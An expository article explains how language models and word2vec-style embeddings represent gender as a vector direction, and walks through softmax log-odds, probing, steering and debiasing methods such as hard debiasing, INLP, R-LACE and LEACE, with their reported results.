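# How language models encode gender and other two-valued concepts in the words they choose

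## How a language model scores words, and what a two-valued concept means there

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Many words form pairs that differ in one respect. *King* and *queen* differ in gender, *child* and *children* in number. Researchers call such a respect a concept, and for more than a decade they have suspected that language models encode concepts as directions, so that the step from the vector (the list of numbers) for *king* to the vector for *queen* would point roughly the same way as the step from *man* to *woman*. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain that if a concept is a direction, simple vector arithmetic should be enough to find out which value of the concept a model is about to express, and to switch it to the other. How well that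 works depends a good deal on the last step of the computation, which turns vectors into probabilities.

### From vectors to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of the probabilities a model assigns to the next word after "so long and thanks for". *All* gets 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To produce text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the longer text.

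The candidates form a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 entries. Google's Gemma-3-4B, on which Park, Nief and colleagues tested steering methods in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), has about 262,000. For each entry, the model stores a list of numbers called an *output vector*. Each vector has 768 numbers in the version of GPT-2 that Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* examines. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model is processing.

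The *context vector* changes from text to text. The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and the top layer produces one list of numbers, as long as an output vector, that summarises the text for predicting the next word. GPT-2 normalises this list before scoring words, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes, so for GPT-2 "context vector" means the normalised list.

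Scoring a word takes one operation, the inner product. The model multiplies the first number of the context vector by the first number of the word's output vector, the second by the second, and so on, and adds up the results. The sum is the word's *logit*. Writing c for the context vector and u(w) for the output vector of word w:

logit(w) = c · u(w)

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* formula turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary:

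P(w | context) = exp(c · u(w)) / sum over all words w′ of exp(c · u(w′))

The divisor is the same for every word, so the formula is often shortened to "P(w | context) is proportional to exp(c · u(w))". Some models also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each word's logit. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) includes a bias in its version of the formula, but GPT-2's output layer has no bias.

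A vocabulary of three words is enough to illustrate the formula. Park, Nief and colleagues discuss the unfinished sentence "He is my", whose possible continuations include *father*, *mother* and *friend*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector has two entries and the context vector is (−1, 1).

| Word | Output vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−1, 1) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
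| mother | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| friend | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |

The first entry carries gender, with male on the negative side. The second is 1 for all three words, so it adds 1 to each logit. This has no effect on the probabilities, because raising every logit by the same amount multiplies the numerator and the divisor by the same factor. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that adding the same vector to all output vectors also leaves every probability unchanged, so the position of an output vector has meaning only relative to the others.

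### Why a concept might be a direction

Differences matter even more when the comparison is between two words. Divide the probability of *mother* by that of *father*, and the shared divisor cancels. Take the logarithm, and what remains is

log [P(mother) / P(father)] = c · u(mother) − c · u(father) = c · (u(mother) − u(father))

The left side is the *log-odds* of the two words. It is positive when *mother* is more likely, negative when *father* is, and zero when the two are equally likely. In the toy vocabulary, the difference of the two output vectors is (2, 0), its inner product with the context vector is −2, and exp(−2) is 0.135, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.090/0.665. *Friend* does not affect this ratio, and adding ten thousand more words would lower both probabilities without changing it.

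For any two words, the difference between their output vectors determines their relative probability in each context. This follows from the formula and holds for every pair, even unrelated words such as *teapot* and *Tuesday*. The linear representation hypothesis adds the claim, which could be false, that many pairs share the same difference, at least in direction.

Park, Choe and Veitch treat a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, as when a sentence switches from French to English and keeps its meaning. A *concept pair* is two words that differ only in the concept, such as *man* and *woman* or *king* and *queen*. (Most papers call this a "counterfactual pair".) The order within the pair is a convention, but it has to be fixed because it determines which way the difference points. If the differences of all the pairs point the same way, that shared direction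 is the *concept direction*. A *neutral word*, such as *friend*, expresses neither value of the concept. Real vocabularies also contain words that are harder to classify.

Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, given a concept direction, the log-odds between the two words in any concept pair equal the inner product of the context vector with that direction, times a positive number specific to the pair. This number can differ between *king*/*queen* and the French *roi*/*reine*, so the same context may shift the odds more in one pair than in the other, but it cannot make the male word more likely in one and the female word more likely in the other.

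According to a lemma in *All or None* (2024), the difference vectors of two pairs are parallel, within the subspace that the lemma considers, exactly when the log-odds of the pairs stay in a fixed proportion across contexts. Parallelism is easier to doubt when stated as a claim about word choice. In an article on chess, the odds of *queen* against *king* change with the state of the game, but there is no reason for the odds of *woman* against *man* to change with them. Real words are therefore unlikely to have perfectly parallel differences. How close they come has to be measured, because the softmax formula doesn't determine it.

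Log-odds can also be used for concepts without a long list of word pairs. To classify a sentence as favourable or unfavourable, Jurafsky and Martin have the model continue a text that ends "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and compare the probabilities of *positive* and *negative* as the next word. A single pair of words stands for the whole concept, and the prompt makes those two words relevant.

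### Probes, steering and erasure

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a concept's value from a vector. The experimenter collects context vectors, labels each one (say, male or female) and fits a formula of the form

P(female | c) = σ(β · c + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a vector with one weight for each entry of c, and b is a constant. Statisticians know this as logistic regression. It has the same shape as the log-odds within a concept pair, with β in place of the difference between output vectors, but the two need not agree. Park, Choe and Veitch give the reason: if the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for gender could pick up on French as well. The difference between *queen* and *king* would not contain that accident. A probe that predicts well has therefore found something that goes along with the concept,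 which may be the concept plus its usual company.

*Steering* means changing a model's vectors while it runs, so that its output expresses a chosen value of the concept. The simplest recipe adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength a, to the context vector. Its effect on the logits follows in one line:

(c + a v) · u(w) = c · u(w) + a (v · u(w))

Each word's logit changes by a times (v · u(w)). This change doesn't depend on the context vector, so it is the same after "He is my" as in the middle of a recipe. The log-odds between any two words are the difference between their logits, so they also shift by a fixed amount. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar result for the log-odds of a concept, but has to assume that a vector is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors. The result for logits at the output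 layer follows from the inner product alone, without that assumption.

GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding the same fixed vector in every context, which gives each word's score a constant bonus or penalty. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses this constant as a rough sign of how probable a word is in general. Words with a strongly negative constant tend to have low probabilities.

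Steering adds the same amount, a (v · u(w)), to a word's logit in every context, but the resulting change in probability depends on the context. Each word's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(a (v · u(w))), and the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A very unlikely word can therefore have its probability doubled many times and still be very unlikely. A word can also lose probability even though its logit rises. As a grows, a word's probability increases only while its v · u(w) is above the vocabulary average, weighted by current probability. That average rises with a because steering moves probability towards the words with the highest values.

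In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show that as the strength increases, the probability of a typical word rises, peaks and then falls. The exceptions are the words with the very highest push, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the very lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Words that belong to the target concept peak later than the others, so there is a range of strengths where steering favours those words and the output has not yet been reduced to a handful of words. The proofs concern a much simplified model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept and no context mixes two, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic. However, the researchers also tested the predictions on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall.

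An *off-target change* is any change that steering makes to the output other than to the concept it targets. For example, a push towards female words might also make *friend* more likely. The push is guaranteed to be fixed only when the experimenter adds v directly before scoring. Much steering happens in earlier layers, and the remaining layers then process the altered vector in ways that can depend on the context.

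*Erasure* changes vectors so that a concept can no longer be read from them. The basic version takes a concept direction v of length one and replaces each vector c by c − (c · v) v, which has no component along v. To check whether the concept is gone, researchers usually train a new probe on the changed vectors. If the probe can still distinguish male from female, the original vectors also encoded that information in other directions.

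### Words, tokens and embeddings

Most current language models score *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, rather than whole words as older models did. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) traces the change to byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbours that most often occur together. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, so a modest vocabulary can cover any text. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but German tokens are often shorter. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia").

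"Word" can usually stand for both words and tokens, but the difference matters for concept pairs. A word that the model splits into several tokens has no output vector of its own, so it cannot enter a pair in the simple way described above. Also, *king*, *King* and *king* with a space in front may be separate tokens with separate output vectors, although a reader would call them one word. Anyone who tests a concept direction on a token-level model is therefore limited to pairs whose members are both in the model's vocabulary.

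The word "embedding" causes more confusion than "token" does, because papers use it for different vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch call the context vector the embedding and the output vector the "unembedding". *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* uses "contextualized embedding" for the context vector. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) uses "output embedding" for the output vector, as distinct from the *input vector*, which represents a word as it enters the model. Many authors call the input vector simply the word's embedding. In some models, including GPT-2, the input and output vectors are identical, so editing a word's stored vector changes both how the model processes the word in a text and how readily it produces the word. To change only how readily the model produces the word, one has to give the output layer its own copy of the vector.

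### Gender as a two-valued concept

Gender is the standard example in this literature, partly because English marks it on a small, familiar set of words and partly because models learn worrying associations with it. Jurafsky and Martin mention the sentence opening "The professor said that". If *he* often follows those words in the training text, a model may come to link professors with men.

The experiments make a modelling choice to treat gender as having two values. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of gender. Grammatical gender is a class to which a language assigns its nouns, lexical gender is part of a word's meaning (as in *mother*), referential gender belongs to the person a text is about, and social gender concerns roles and identity. Language researchers mostly work with the first three, so they tend to use two categories, even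 though gender as people live it does not divide neatly in two. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews 189 papers on bias, of which 151 focus on gender and 138 of those treat it as strictly binary. Of the 138, 114 acknowledge this as a limitation, often explaining that the labelled datasets contain only binary categories. *ProText* (2026) finds that most work on gender bias still focuses on binary gender.

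The mathematics also encourages treating gender as two-valued, because log-odds compare two words and a direction has two ends. Grammatical number raises the same issue in a milder form. English has only singular and plural, but Arabic and Slovene also have a dual, for exactly two. The pronoun *they* has an output vector and a logit like every other word in the vocabulary. An experiment on *he* and *she* can count *they* as neutral or leave it out, and that decision affects which changes count as off-target.

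## The he–she direction in word2vec

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. They took the vectors from a recurrent language model, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. When they subtracted *man* from *king* and added *woman*, the nearest word to the result was *queen*.

Mikolov's group then released word2vec, a faster method that trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours. It gives each word a single static vector, meaning one that stays the same in every sentence. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used static vectors to find a gender direction, measure stereotypes along it and then try to remove them.

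### Projecting occupations onto she–he

They worked mainly with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which have 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped any with capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They scaled every vector to length one, so the inner product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them.

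The simplest measurement subtracts the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* and takes the inner product of each occupation word's vector with the difference. A positive result means the word is closer to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the male end. The researchers chose *she* and *he* because both are frequent and have few other senses, whereas *man* can also mean mankind.

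Ten US crowd workers then rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings had a moderate rank correlation with the projections (0.51, where 1 would mean identical orderings). A second set of vectors, made from web pages with a method called GloVe, ordered the occupations much as the Google News vectors did (a correlation of 0.81). *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) reports a closer match with human judgement. It averaged the difference within each of several word pairs to get a direction in the Google News vectors, and the projections had a correlation of 0.88 with survey ratings of the same words' gender.

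### Ten pairs and their common direction

A single pair reflects the quirks of its two words, so Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs. To test them, they asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition (such as *waitress*) and words associated with women or men by stereotype (such as *sewing*), and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender in each list. For each pair, they classified a word as female if it was closer to the pair's female word than to its male word. The table shows the share of words classified correctly using each pair.

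| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Most of the figures fall between 80% and 90%, and the two columns are close to each other. A direction computed from pairs like *daughter* and *son* picks up the gender associations of *sewing* and *football* almost as well as the gender in the meaning of *waitress*, so the vectors do not separate the two kinds of information.

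To combine the pairs, the researchers used principal component analysis. Let d₁ to d₁₀ be the ten differences, each scaled to length one. The first principal component is the unit vector g that makes

(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

as large as possible, and this sum divided by ten is the share of the variance that g explains. If the ten differences were perpendicular to one another, no direction could explain more than a tenth. In the Google News vectors the first component explains the majority, and the shares of the others are far smaller. For ten random vectors the shares decline much more gradually. The pairs are not parallel, but they have one dominant direction in common, and g became the gender direction.

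"The majority of the variance" refers only to those ten differences. *The Geometry of Culture* reports that gender accounts for 0.57% of the variance across all the words in the Google News vectors. The highest share for any single direction is 3.65%, and the average over 300 perpendicular directions is 0.33%. The variance is thus spread over many directions, and gender accounts for somewhat more of it than average.

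Bolukbasi and colleagues measure bias as the average absolute cosine between g and words that ought to be neutral. For 327 occupations it is 0.08, which they take to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the typical occupation aligns with g only a little more than chance would produce. The ordering of the occupations is stronger evidence.

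### Neutralise, then equalise

The researchers wanted *nurse* to be equally close to *he* and *she*, and *queen* to stay female. Their procedure, *hard debiasing*, requires the direction g, a list of words to neutralise and a list of word pairs to equalise.

Neutralising is erasure applied to the listed words only. The algorithm removes each word's component along g and rescales the result to length one.

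Neutralising a word is not enough to make it equally close to both members of every pair, because the members can differ in ways other than gender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first entry of each vector represents gender and the second relates to childcare. Let *grandmother* be (0.6, 0.8, 0), *grandfather* (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and the neutralised *babysit* (0, 1, 0). The inner product of *babysit* is 0.8 with *grandmother* and 0 with *grandfather*.

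Equalising removes such differences. For each pair, the algorithm averages the two vectors and deletes the average's component along g, which leaves a vector ν. It then places the two words on either side of ν:

female word = ν + s g, male word = ν − s g, with s = √(1 − |ν|²)

The value of s is chosen to give both words length one again. In the example, ν is (0, 0.4, 0.4) and s is about 0.82, so the grandparents become (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4). *Babysit* now has an inner product of 0.4 with each. Placing the words symmetrically also keeps *male* and *female* distinct. Both lie on the female side of g in the Google News vectors, so rescaling them without centring would have given them the same vector.

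Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that equalising also removes some useful distinctions. For example, people say "grandfather a regulation" but not "grandmother a regulation", and the equalised vectors no longer reflect this. The researchers also offer a milder version, soft debiasing, which preserves more of the original similarities, but it removed less of the bias.

To test the result, a program searched for word pairs whose difference was as close to parallel to she–he as possible. The words in each pair had to be within a distance of 1 so that they would be related in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Before debiasing, a majority called 19% of them stereotyped, including *sewing*–*carpentry* and *nurse*–*surgeon*. After hard debiasing, the figure was 6%. The number of appropriate pairs, such as *queen*–*king*, stayed about the same, and scores on standard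 tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

Much of this drop follows from the geometry. After equalising, she − he lies exactly along g, while the difference between two neutralised words has no component along g. Any pair of neutralised words, such as *sewing*–*carpentry*, therefore scores zero and cannot reappear. The stereotyped pairs that remained, such as *hostess*–*bartender* and *maid*–*housekeeper*, each include a word from the list of gender-specific words, which the algorithm does not neutralise.

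A less circular check ranked occupations by how much closer they were to *softball* than to *football*. In the original vectors, *receptionist* was near the top, and the researchers attributed 67% of its similarity with *softball* to gender. After debiasing, *infielder* and *major leaguer* replaced such words near the top of the list. This is only one example, and the researchers concede that indirect bias is hard to quantify. Later work found that much of it remained after debiasing.

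### The answer that the analogy search rules out

The paper's title comes from an analogy puzzle that the vectors seemed to complete with *homemaker*. However, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) show in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the search could not have returned *computer programmer*. The usual method looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, computer programmer) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

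and the standard code skips the three words in the query. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix and give the reason for it: for many queries the best match is the word one started from. Nissim and colleagues lifted the exclusion and ran the famous examples again on the Google News vectors.

| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
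| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Excluding the input words from the possible answers also improves results on analogies that don't involve stereotypes. On the standard set of analogy questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when the input words were allowed. Most of the wrong answers repeated the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The difference between *man* and *woman* is small compared with the distance from *king* to its neighbours, so adding that difference to *king* gives a point that is still closest to *king*.

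A concept direction only has to point the right way, so a short step can be enough. The objection therefore weakens analogies as evidence more than it weakens the direction itself. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do contain human biases, and they cite other work that measures them. At least one stereotype also survived their own reruns. When they relaxed the restrictions on Bolukbasi and colleagues' parallel-difference search, it still completed "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to …" with *nurse*.

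That search is also sensitive enough that a researcher can get a biased or an unbiased answer by changing the settings. With *man* and *woman* as the pair, *doctor* led to *midwife* at the original settings, to *doctors* when the answer had to be slightly closer to *doctor*, and to *gynecologist* with the full vocabulary. The earlier cutoff of 50,000 entries had excluded *gynecologist*, which is the 51,839th most frequent.

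### The association test and real occupations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, avoided analogies altogether. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, female names with words about family. Their word embedding association test replaces reaction times with cosines. For a word w, a set A of female words and a set B of male words, the association is

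s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The test takes the difference in average association between two groups of target words, such as arts and mathematics, and divides it by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words. It then shuffles the words between the groups to estimate how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, male names were associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The maximum for groups of equal size is 2, so the two sets of names hardly overlap in these associations. Female words were also closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing these effect sizes with those from human subjects, because the "subjects" here are words, eight to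 a group.

They say their method needs no algebraic formulation of bias, but it is closely related to the she–he projection. For unit vectors, s(w) is the inner product of w with (average female vector − average male vector). If the female set contains only *she* and the male set only *he*, this is exactly the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each occupation, using 2015 US labour statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names shared by men and women, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. So the position of *nurse* along the direction reflects the share of nurses who are women, along with whatever people assume about nurses. Bolukbasi and colleagues grant that such statistics could be useful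 in particular applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutral vectors because software can amplify the pattern.

### Projecting every word, and a direction from names

Hard debiasing requires someone to decide which words are neutral. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) skipped that step and removed the gender direction from every word, including *he* and *she*. They used GloVe vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia.

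They also found a direction without using word pairs. They averaged the vectors of ten common male names, did the same for ten female names, and took the difference, because names like *John* and *Amy* are not opposites in the way *he* and *she* are. The cosine between this direction and the one from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of about 36 degrees. That is a close match in 300 dimensions, though the two directions are far from identical.

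One of their tests ranks occupations by similarity to the average male word, then by similarity to the average female word, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means gender makes no difference to the order. The second row of the table shows the same test with names in place of the gendered words. The third row shows the association test for career and family, where a lower score is better.

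| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Projection, word pairs | Projection, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation rankings, gendered words | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Occupation rankings, names | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Association test | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Standard analogies | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

The results only partly support Dev and Phillips's conclusion that simple projection works better than hard debiasing. Each direction does best when the test uses the kind of words that defined it, and on names, projection along the word-pair direction does worse than hard debiasing. On the association test, the three methods perform almost equally, and all leave about three quarters of the original effect. Projection is simpler, though, and it lowered word-similarity scores less.

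The researchers also tried changing the training text instead of the vectors. They swapped gendered words such as *he* and *she* throughout Wikipedia with a probability of one half, then trained new vectors. The association test score fell to 1.164, but the agreement between occupation rankings for male and female names dropped from 0.832 to 0.714. The swapping did not change the names, which still carried gender.

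### From static vectors to an output layer

Subtracting word vectors also works in a language model, because the difference between two words' output vectors determines their log-odds in every context. Principal component analysis and averaging work just as well on output vectors.

A projection onto the he–she direction means something different in word2vec than in a language model. Word2vec trains an input vector and an output vector for each word, but users normally keep only the input vectors, so there is no context vector to multiply them by and no softmax to turn the results into probabilities. A large cosine between *nurse* and *she* shows that the two words occur in similar surroundings. Predicting whether a language model will continue "The nurse said that" with *she* requires the context vector for that text, to which the stored vector for *nurse* contributes at most indirectly.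 Scaling every vector to length one also leaves cosines unchanged, whereas doing this to a language model's output vectors would change almost every logit.

Researchers soon adapted both tools to models in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of the association test that places the target and attribute words in sentence templates. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, removed the he–she direction from the layers of one such model, ELMo, and from the input vectors that another, BERT, uses for pieces of words.

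If g is exactly the difference between the output vectors of *she* and *he*, removing this direction from every word in an output layer would give the two words the same logit in every context. The model would then be as likely to write *she* as *he* after "The king said that".

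## What remains after the gender direction is removed

After hard debiasing, *nurse* is as close to *he* as to *she*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that such neighbours are enough to identify which gender a word leaned towards before debiasing. Researchers have since developed methods that remove more, some with a mathematical guarantee that linear probes cannot recover gender. However, a language model's softmax can recover information that a linear probe cannot.

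### Neutral words keep their neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg examined two sets of debiased vectors, the Google News vectors after hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained gender-neutral GloVe from scratch in 2018 to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which a user can drop. For comparison, Gonen and Goldberg used the Google News vectors before debiasing and ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text as the gender-neutral ones. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother*, and labelled the others female or male by their projection onto the he–she direction in the comparison vectors.

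They then grouped the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words into two clusters by distance, without using the labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. They used a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries and so doesn't depend on a single direction. Finally, they counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the word's original projection.

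| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the gender labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the non-linear classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

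These results occur because removing the gender direction barely moves the neutral words relative to one another. If two neutral words have components a₁ and a₂ along that direction, deleting the components lowers the words' inner product by a₁a₂. Typical occupations in the Google News vectors have components of about 0.08, so their inner product falls by about 0.006. Even for two words with components of 0.3, it falls by only 0.09. Words that leaned toward the same gender therefore stay close together, and a program given the gender of a few can predict the rest.

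The remaining pattern partly reflects subject matter. The most male-leaning words included *rookie*, *training_camp* and *journeyman*, and the most female-leaning included *bra* and *breastfeeding*. Sports terms would form a cluster even if the vectors contained no gender information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about *chemist*, which may count as male by its neighbours simply because other scientific words originally leaned male. Gonen and Goldberg see the danger in these remaining associations, because a program that screens job applications can learn to favour men from stereotypically male words without using *he* or *she*.

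### Removing one probe after another

*Null It Out* introduced a method that learns which directions to remove instead of starting from word pairs. It is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the probe's weight vector β.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

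Each round removes one dimension, and every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 female-leaning, 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after all 35. Removing the differences between ten hand-picked pairs of words, such as *she* and *he*, instead left it at 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

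INLP also broke up the clusters, reducing the overlap between two automatically formed clusters and the gender labels from 100% to 0.31%. The neighbours changed much less. Across professions, the correlation between original bias and the share of biased neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, although the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. Whether gender seems to be gone therefore depends on the classifier used to test for it, even among non-linear classifiers.

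### One direction or many

Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that a single direction was enough. Their method, R-LACE, sets up a game between a probe and a projection. The probe's weights β change to lower its prediction error, while the projection P changes to raise it:

minimise over β, maximise over P: sum of loss(gender, β · Pc) over all vectors c

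The projection may remove only a fixed number of dimensions, and training alternates between the projection and the classifier until neither can improve much. On GloVe vectors, removing one dimension brought a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 dimensions.

The difference was just as large on short biographies that BERT had turned into vectors. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. A good method should lower the accuracy of gender prediction to that level without making the person's profession harder to predict.

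| Method | Dimensions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why a probe's direction is a poor one to remove. The probes it discusses are trained to find the widest gap between the two groups, and the members nearest the gap determine the direction. The remaining members of the two groups may differ from each other along another direction.

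An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose two texts about women have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 5), and two about men have (−1, −1) and (−1, −5). The closest vectors from the two groups are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the probe's direction is (1, 1). Removing this direction from a vector (x, y) leaves only the value of x − y. That value is 0 and −4 for the women's texts and 0 and 4 for the men's, so a new probe can still classify three of the four texts correctly.

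The averages of the two groups, (1, 3) and (−1, −3), differ along the direction (1, 3). If that direction is removed instead, only the value of 3x − y remains. It is 2 and −2 for the women's texts and −2 and 2 for the men's, so the two groups are then identical. INLP would need a second round to make them identical, and that round would delete the only dimension left.

In this example, gender takes up one or two dimensions of the same vectors depending on the method, so the number of INLP rounds does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments and found that one projection along the difference between the averages achieved what took 10 to 15 projections with INLP. INLP had also improved the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity, from 0.373 to 0.489. The single projection did not improve agreement, but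 adding random projections to it produced the same gain as INLP, so that benefit evidently had nothing to do with gender.

Removing one direction prevents only linear classifiers from predicting gender. After R-LACE removed that direction from the GloVe vectors, two non-linear classifiers still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy.

### Equal averages and what they guarantee

Gender is linearly erased when no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if the average vector is the same for texts about women and texts about men.

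The first half has a short proof. A linear probe gives each vector c the score β · c + b, so a group's average score is the score of its average vector, and groups with equal average vectors have equal average scores. The usual loss functions are convex, so a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore gives a constant guess whose average loss is no higher than the probe's.

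Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance. Let Δ be the difference between the two group averages, m the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. For a concept with two values, and if Σ has an inverse, the general formula reduces to

new c = c − t(c) Δ, with t(c) = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − m) / (Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

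Every vector moves along Δ, and t(c) determines how far. In the example with four texts, t(c) is ½ for the women's texts and −½ for the men's, so each group moves by (1, 3) towards the other. The mean squared distance moved is 10, compared with 13.6 for removing the component along Δ.

The guarantee applies to the data used to compute the formula, and it concerns loss, not the number of correct answers. Suppose three women's texts score −1, −1 and 2, and three men's texts score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a rule that labels negative scores as women's and positive scores as men's classifies four of the six texts correctly. A probe trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex loss, would not find this rule.

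Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. The vectors evidently still contained information that a newly trained classifier could use to treat women and men differently.

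A linear probe can therefore miss gender information that remains after erasure. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) applied R-LACE to BERT's vectors for words that are not explicitly gendered. A linear probe's accuracy dropped from 99.95% to 48.7%. However, the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.601, as did the effect size for the association of names with career and family words, from 1.17 to 1.13. These two measures involve no training, so they don't depend on what kind of boundary a probe can learn.

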